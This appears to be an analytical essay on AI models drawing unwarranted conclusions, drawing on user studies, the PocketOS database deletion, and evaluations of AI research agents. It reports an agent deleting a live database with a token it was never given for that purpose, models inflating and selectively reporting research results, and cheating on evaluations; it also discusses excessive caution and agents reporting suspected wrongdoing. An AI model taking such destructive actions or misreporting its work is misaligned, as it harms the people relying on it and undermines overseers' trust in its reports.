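| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% |
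| 1b: saved advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: participants also rate their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 2, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 3, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appears automatically | 35% | 1% |
| 4, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, participants who had the model were right on 9.2% of the questions, compared with 27.5% for those who worked alone. In the second experiment, their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30. They answered more questions but got fewer right in total, so some of them must have missed questions they would have got right alone.

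When money was at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and declining cost nothing. These incentives made participants ask for advice less often and improved their accuracy when they had the model, but participants still rarely declined. In the third experiment, those with the model were right on 16% of the questions and wrong on 76%, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for those without it.

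The researchers chose the questions because the model got them wrong, so the 9.2% does not measure how accurate people are with AI in general. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six questions correctly.

The choice also affects how unreasonable the participants look. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on a tool that is usually wrong can't count as sensible delegation. But the participants had little way of knowing that the tool was so bad at these questions. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, following it would earn an average of 8 cents per question under the same rules, and declining would forfeit that money. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually right reduces declining as much.

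The experiments also did not compare confident wrong advice with hedged wrong advice. According to IBM's account of the research, which includes an interview with Capraro, the research provides no evidence on whether uncertainty labels or links to sources would help. The experiments therefore support the premise that people act on a model's unsupported answers, but do not show that a more careful model would have changed what people did.

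Knowing in general that chatbots make mistakes may not protect people much. *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (Duke University Libraries, 2026) describes a 2025 study of Duke students, 94% of whom believed that AI's accuracy varies significantly between subjects. Someone can believe this and still not know which answer is wrong. Ninety percent of the students wanted clearer information about a tool's limitations.

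Cases from outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* recounts the rescue of three hikers on Mount Shasta in California who had planned their climb with Google's Gemini. The county sheriff said Gemini had advised them to take far less food and water than they needed. The hikers also reached the summit at seven in the evening and tried to come down in the dark, so it is unclear how much Gemini contributed to their trouble.

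### A database deleted on an assumption

An agent can act on a conclusion before anyone has read it. The best-documented case of an agent destroying data in this way involves PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses.

On Friday, April 24, 2026, the company's coding agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It came across login details that did not match. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what it did next:

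1. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
2. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage website addresses, but the token also gave the agent permission to delete storage.
3. It sent a single deletion command, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation.

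The volume held the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the data. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers at their counters. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping clients reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The loss was not permanent, because Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, confirms that the customer recovered everything.

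When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and "didn't verify". If that account is accurate, this is a clear case of jumping to a conclusion, since the agent could have read Railway's documentation or asked Crane. But a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action, especially when the person asking is plainly angry.

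Railway confirms that the agent found the token and used it to delete a live volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Whatever the agent's reasoning was, it took a destructive step without finding out what that step would destroy.

Other reports describe more lasting damage, in less detail. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5, a newer model, mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups recovered only part of the data. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of work. These cases make the third premise plausible, but they don't show how often such losses happen, because news outlets have no reason to cover the deletions that an agent checked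 first.

### Accusing someone on thin evidence

A model that jumps to conclusions might make a false accusation, and restoring a backup can't undo that harm. For example, it might tell an employer that a worker has committed fraud, or add a detail to a police document that makes a suspect look guilty. Few studies measure how often models do this, and most of the relevant work analyses the risk without testing for it.

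*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) considers language models that help police prepare material for a case. It warns that anything a model adds or leaves out could strengthen a weak case or weaken a strong one. If a model drafts a witness statement containing a detail the witness never gave, and an officer corrects it, the original draft should still go on the list of unused material, so the invented detail remains part of the record. It also notes that officers leave things out without AI, and that using an automated tool may make them more alert to omissions.

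An agent could also report someone on its own initiative. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that society should protect whistleblowing by artificial agents and perhaps even require it. The paper cites a definition of whistleblowing that includes wrongdoing that is only "suspected or anticipated", so an agent could meet it without proof. That makes it important to verify reports and protect people against false ones, and the paper also calls for a system to do both.

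Reports need to be verified because false ones can outnumber true ones when wrongdoing is rare, as with a grader's flags. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 expense claims, 10 of them fraudulent, and wrongly reports one in every thousand honest claims. It then accuses about 100 honest people and catches at most 10 dishonest ones. If the agent sends its reports to an auditor who checks the receipts, the false ones waste some of the auditor's time, but they do much more harm to innocent people if they go to the police or the press.

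Agents can also be too quick to accept blame. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies how agents damage correct work after a user falsely blames them for a fault. In the test, the evidence that would clear the agent is in a remote system it can't reach. The agent can check its own files, which show nothing wrong but don't explain the fault the user reports. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

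The test separately records whether the agent accepts the blame and whether it changes anything. It then runs a fixed series of events that succeed if the work is intact and fail visibly if the agent has weakened it. An apology that changes nothing does little harm, but an agent that "repairs" sound work has acted on an accusation as if it were an established fact. Agents may accept undeserved blame, which is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the confession in the PocketOS case.

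### Research results that look better than they are

Companies increasingly use models to do research, including research on AI. If a model overstates its results, other people may build on a finding that does not exist.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method for training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared each model's method with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

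Both models reported better results than this. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Suppose a useless method's scores vary randomly around the baseline with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single run will match the baseline on average, but the best of ten will beat it by about 1.5 points, so a reader who sees only the best score will think the method works.

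Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both described their mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work their methods drew on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out what a reader most needed to know.

Unlike in the PocketOS case, the models did not lack evidence. According to their records, both recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. The conclusion they wrote was unwarranted, even if they had not drawn it themselves. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

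The only harm in this test was the researchers' wasted time, because they checked every result. They point out that having to do so reduces the value of using AI for research. A team that trusted the write-ups could waste far more, and if the research were about safety, the team might rely on a safeguard that does not work.

### How often, how bad and with what aims

Discussions of cases like these often treat three questions as one: how often a model draws unwarranted conclusions, how much harm those conclusions do, and whether they show that the model has bad aims. The answers can differ widely for the same case.

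| | How often | How bad | Sign of bad aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty replies to health questions | Common in tests | From harmless to dangerous | None |
| The PocketOS deletion | Unknown | Severe for a weekend, then reversed | None, since the agent was trying to repair a fault |
| Inflated research write-ups | Both models in one small test | Wasted effort, or worse if nobody checks | Unclear, since the models recognised the inflation |

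A fault can be dangerous without being frequent or malicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agent completes 100,000 tasks a month and makes two kinds of error.

| | Rate | Errors per month | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial error, such as a wrong file name | 1 in 50 | 2,000 | $5 | $10,000 |
| Permanent deletion of important data | 1 in 50,000 | 2 | $200,000 | $400,000 |

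Trivial errors are 1,000 times as common as deletions, but deletions cost 40 times as much in total. Halving trivial errors would save $5,000 a month, while preventing a single deletion would save $200,000. A review of 1,000 random tasks would probably find about 20 trivial errors and no deletions, so the agent would look slightly careless but entirely safe.

This result depends on the deletions being permanent. If working backups reduced the cost of each deletion to $2,000, the two deletions would cost $4,000, which is less than the trivial errors cost. An estimate of how dangerous a model is therefore depends on safeguards such as backups, as well as on which mistakes the model makes and how often.

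### Whether progress will solve it

One objection is that jumping to conclusions is ordinary unreliability, which every new technology has and which engineers reduce over time. On this view, it doesn't need its own category of safety problem, because the companies that sell these models already have a strong incentive to make them more accurate.

The record of earlier faults supports this view. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the tests behind them on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

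| Status by September 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) |
| Persists | 8 (16%) |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) |

Several findings that no longer hold for recent models concern behavior closely related to jumping to conclusions. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, while recent leading models rarely invent a citation. Models have also largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them. Results from experiments with 2024 and 2025 models may be out of date too, including much of the evidence on premature closure and overconfidence.

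The findings that last are mostly about preferences and judgment. For example, models that grade other models' work now favour their own output more strongly than the original study found, and their praise follows the user's preferences more closely. Knowing when there is enough evidence is arguably a matter of judgment too, but findings about judgment don't always last. Seven of the ten findings about models as judges and raters had expired or weakened. None of this directly measures how long the tendency to jump to conclusions will last.

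Recent cases show that the problem has not disappeared. Crane stressed that PocketOS was using the most expensive class of model, so that nobody could blame a cheap one. In Epoch AI's follow-up test, the newer GPT-6 Astra achieved the best score with a method based on the human paper's technique. It had evidently learned the technique in training, but it did not mention it or say that its method built on existing work. Claude Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although the change contributed little to its score.

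The number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. If the rate drops to a tenth of its previous level while companies give agents 20 times as many tasks, the number of errors doubles. The average harm per error may also rise, because people tend to give a more capable agent more valuable things to work on.

The fourth premise is only that greater capability does not remove the fault *by itself*. Newer Claude models did much better in Anthropic's tests of biased reasoning, but the company had also found that training on exercises which rewarded a model for accepting failure reduced the bias. If the improvement comes partly from such training, it depends partly on developers thinking the fault is worth training against. They have commercial reasons to do that training, so the objection could still be right about the outcome, but it does not follow that they can ignore the problem and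 wait.

### What stress tests exaggerate

Researchers often create unusual conditions to provoke a fault, and readers can easily mistake the rate under those conditions for the rate in ordinary use. The film experiments, for example, used questions selected because the model got them wrong. In an experiment on medical advice, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated stubborn patients (*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*).

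The researchers turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations with an artificial patient. In the ordinary version, the patient described the case fully. In the biased version, the patient believed a wrong diagnosis and kept emphasising whatever seemed to support it, though the facts against it stayed in the conversation. After three rounds, the model chose a diagnosis from four options.

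| | Accuracy, ordinary patient | Accuracy, biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the biased patient. The larger models lost much less accuracy, which fits the view that the problem shrinks as models improve. All of these models are now old. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the problem than the models' choice of wrong answers. In every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's own theory, which Zuo and colleagues take as a sign of systematic conformity, but with three wrong options, about a third would match by chance.

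Few real patients are as single-minded as this one, and the researchers say they meant to simulate a strong case. To estimate the effect in ordinary use, one would multiply the fall in accuracy by the share of consultations that resemble the test. If that share were 5%, an invented figure, GPT-4o's fall of 8.5 points would lower its overall accuracy by only about 0.4 points. That would still mean about 4,000 additional wrong diagnoses per million consultations.

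The objection is right that stress tests do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, but they do show the conditions under which it fails. For rare and severe errors, there may be no other way to find this out before someone gets hurt. In the invented example with two kinds of error, testing the agent 100 times on a misleadingly labelled database would reveal more about deletions than reviewing 1,000 ordinary tasks.

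### Permissions, backups and human approval

Engineers have a different objection, which is that the methods they already use to protect systems against people's hasty decisions also work on agents. Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* applies this argument to PocketOS, where a careless contractor with the same access could have done the same damage. It identifies four failures: the token had far too much power, the deletion needed no confirmation, the backups were in the same place as the data, and nobody had to approve an irreversible command.

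This is a strong objection. A limit on permissions works whether an agent has misread the evidence, has bad aims or is under an attacker's control, and an engineer can verify the limit without understanding the model. A written instruction offers less protection. According to Crane, the agent ran a destructive command that the user hadn't asked for, even though its rules prohibited this. Crane also argues that real enforcement has to come from the systems an agent connects to.

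At the time, Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older route that the agent used deleted data at once. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since made every deletion reversible for 48 hours and is reconsidering how it presents the different kinds of token. With that delay in place, the model's guess would have caused only a brief interruption.

The case also shows that such controls depend on someone anticipating each route to a disaster. Railway had protected one route but not the other. Mondaq describes the deletion command as unauthenticated, but Railway says it carried a valid token, in which case an access check would have let it through. A 48-hour delay also helps only if someone notices the mistake in that time.

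Human approval has a further weakness when the person relies on the agent's description. If the PocketOS agent had asked, "May I delete an unused staging volume to fix the login problem?", a busy engineer might well have said yes, even though the request rested on the same unchecked assumption. Participants in the film experiments seldom withheld judgment once a model had offered an answer. Approval is more useful if the system itself shows what the command will affect, for example "This volume contains the live database."

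External controls, such as permission systems, are probably the quickest way to prevent serious harm from agents with access to valuable systems. But some conclusions reach people without passing through any control, as when a chatbot tells someone whether a chest pain is serious or a team reads a model's research summary. Preventing harm from this kind of advice and reporting depends much more on the model itself.

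A second model can sometimes help guard against bad advice. When Zuo and colleagues had a reasoning model, o1-mini, make the diagnosis from the finished conversation, accuracy with the biased patient rose by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models. Instructions to watch for bias had much less effect. But o1-mini may simply have been better at diagnosis, so the gain does not prove that separating the conversation from the diagnosis helped.

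### The cost of too much caution

A model that avoids jumping to conclusions may still do harm if it never reaches one. Someone who asks at night whether two medicines are safe together may take both if the chatbot only recommends seeing a doctor. A model that investigates defects but leaves every case open lets a known defect injure more people. If an agent asks for permission at every step, its user may start approving requests without reading them, including the one that matters.

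People also react poorly to refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants perceived invented answers as more confident than refusals. Explaining the refusals did not reliably change this. Participants also did not perceive a system's answers as more confident when it sometimes refused, although the refusals could have suggested that it answered only when it was sure. A cautious model may therefore lose users to a less careful one that sounds more confident.

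We can estimate the cost of asking for confirmation at the invented company with 100,000 tasks a month. Suppose that asking prevents 90% of the permanent deletions and that each interruption costs $10 of somebody's time.

| Policy | Interruptions | Cost of interruptions | Saved without backups | Saved with backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whenever unsure | 5,000 | $50,000 | $360,000 | $3,600 |
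| Ask only before deleting data | 500 | $5,000 | $360,000 | $3,600 |

Both policies are worthwhile only when there are no backups, and in that case asking only before deletions achieves the same result for a tenth of the cost. The objection to excessive caution therefore supports reserving caution for decisions where a mistake would do serious damage, but it doesn't justify an agent guessing before an irreversible step.

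### Unreliability or dishonesty

All the objections so far treat an unwarranted conclusion as a malfunction. Another view is that it concerns a model's honesty and judgment, which matter even when an error does no damage. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for that model, thezvi reads the report as evidence of "a lying problem" and a willingness to override users' restrictions, and calls this both an immediate practical concern and frightening in the long term.

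The argument for this view is that when a model states guesses and findings in the same way, readers can't tell which claims to check, so the findings lose much of their value too. Someone who knows that a thermometer reads two degrees too high can subtract two degrees, but someone who reads "I tested the code and it works" can't make a similar correction. Errors stated as findings are therefore worse than the same number of errors that the model has marked as uncertain.

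Models need judgment because nobody can write a rule for every situation. PocketOS had a rule against destructive commands, and in its confession the agent quoted the part about "git" commands, which change a project's code history. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command. But a sensible engineer would see that the reason for the rule applies even more strongly to deleting a database, and developers want models to make the same inference.

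Calling the fault dishonest does not require proof that a model intends to deceive. People call someone dishonest for reporting a check they did not carry out, even if that person sincerely expected it to succeed. But intent affects what a developer should worry about next. A model that misjudges evidence will make mistakes wherever evidence is unclear, and better evidence should help. A model that misleads people to get a reward may hide its conduct when someone looks more closely, so better evidence about the task would not help.

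Two observations could help to tell them apart. Honest errors should sometimes make a model's work look better and sometimes worse, so it is suspicious if they nearly always make it look better. Both write-ups in Epoch AI's test erred in that direction. It is also suspicious if a model's reasoning mentions a problem that its report leaves out, which also happened in that test. Neither observation is proof, because training that rewards impressive results could produce both patterns without giving a model any lasting aim to deceive. The PocketOS deletion shows neither pattern, since it didn't make the agent's work look better and the agent admitted it as soon as Crane asked.

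Misleading conduct makes models harder to assess, whatever its cause. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI, in its safety report, acknowledges instances of GPT-5.6 Sol "fabricating research results", and that METR found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. METR was trying to estimate the length of software task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours when attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.
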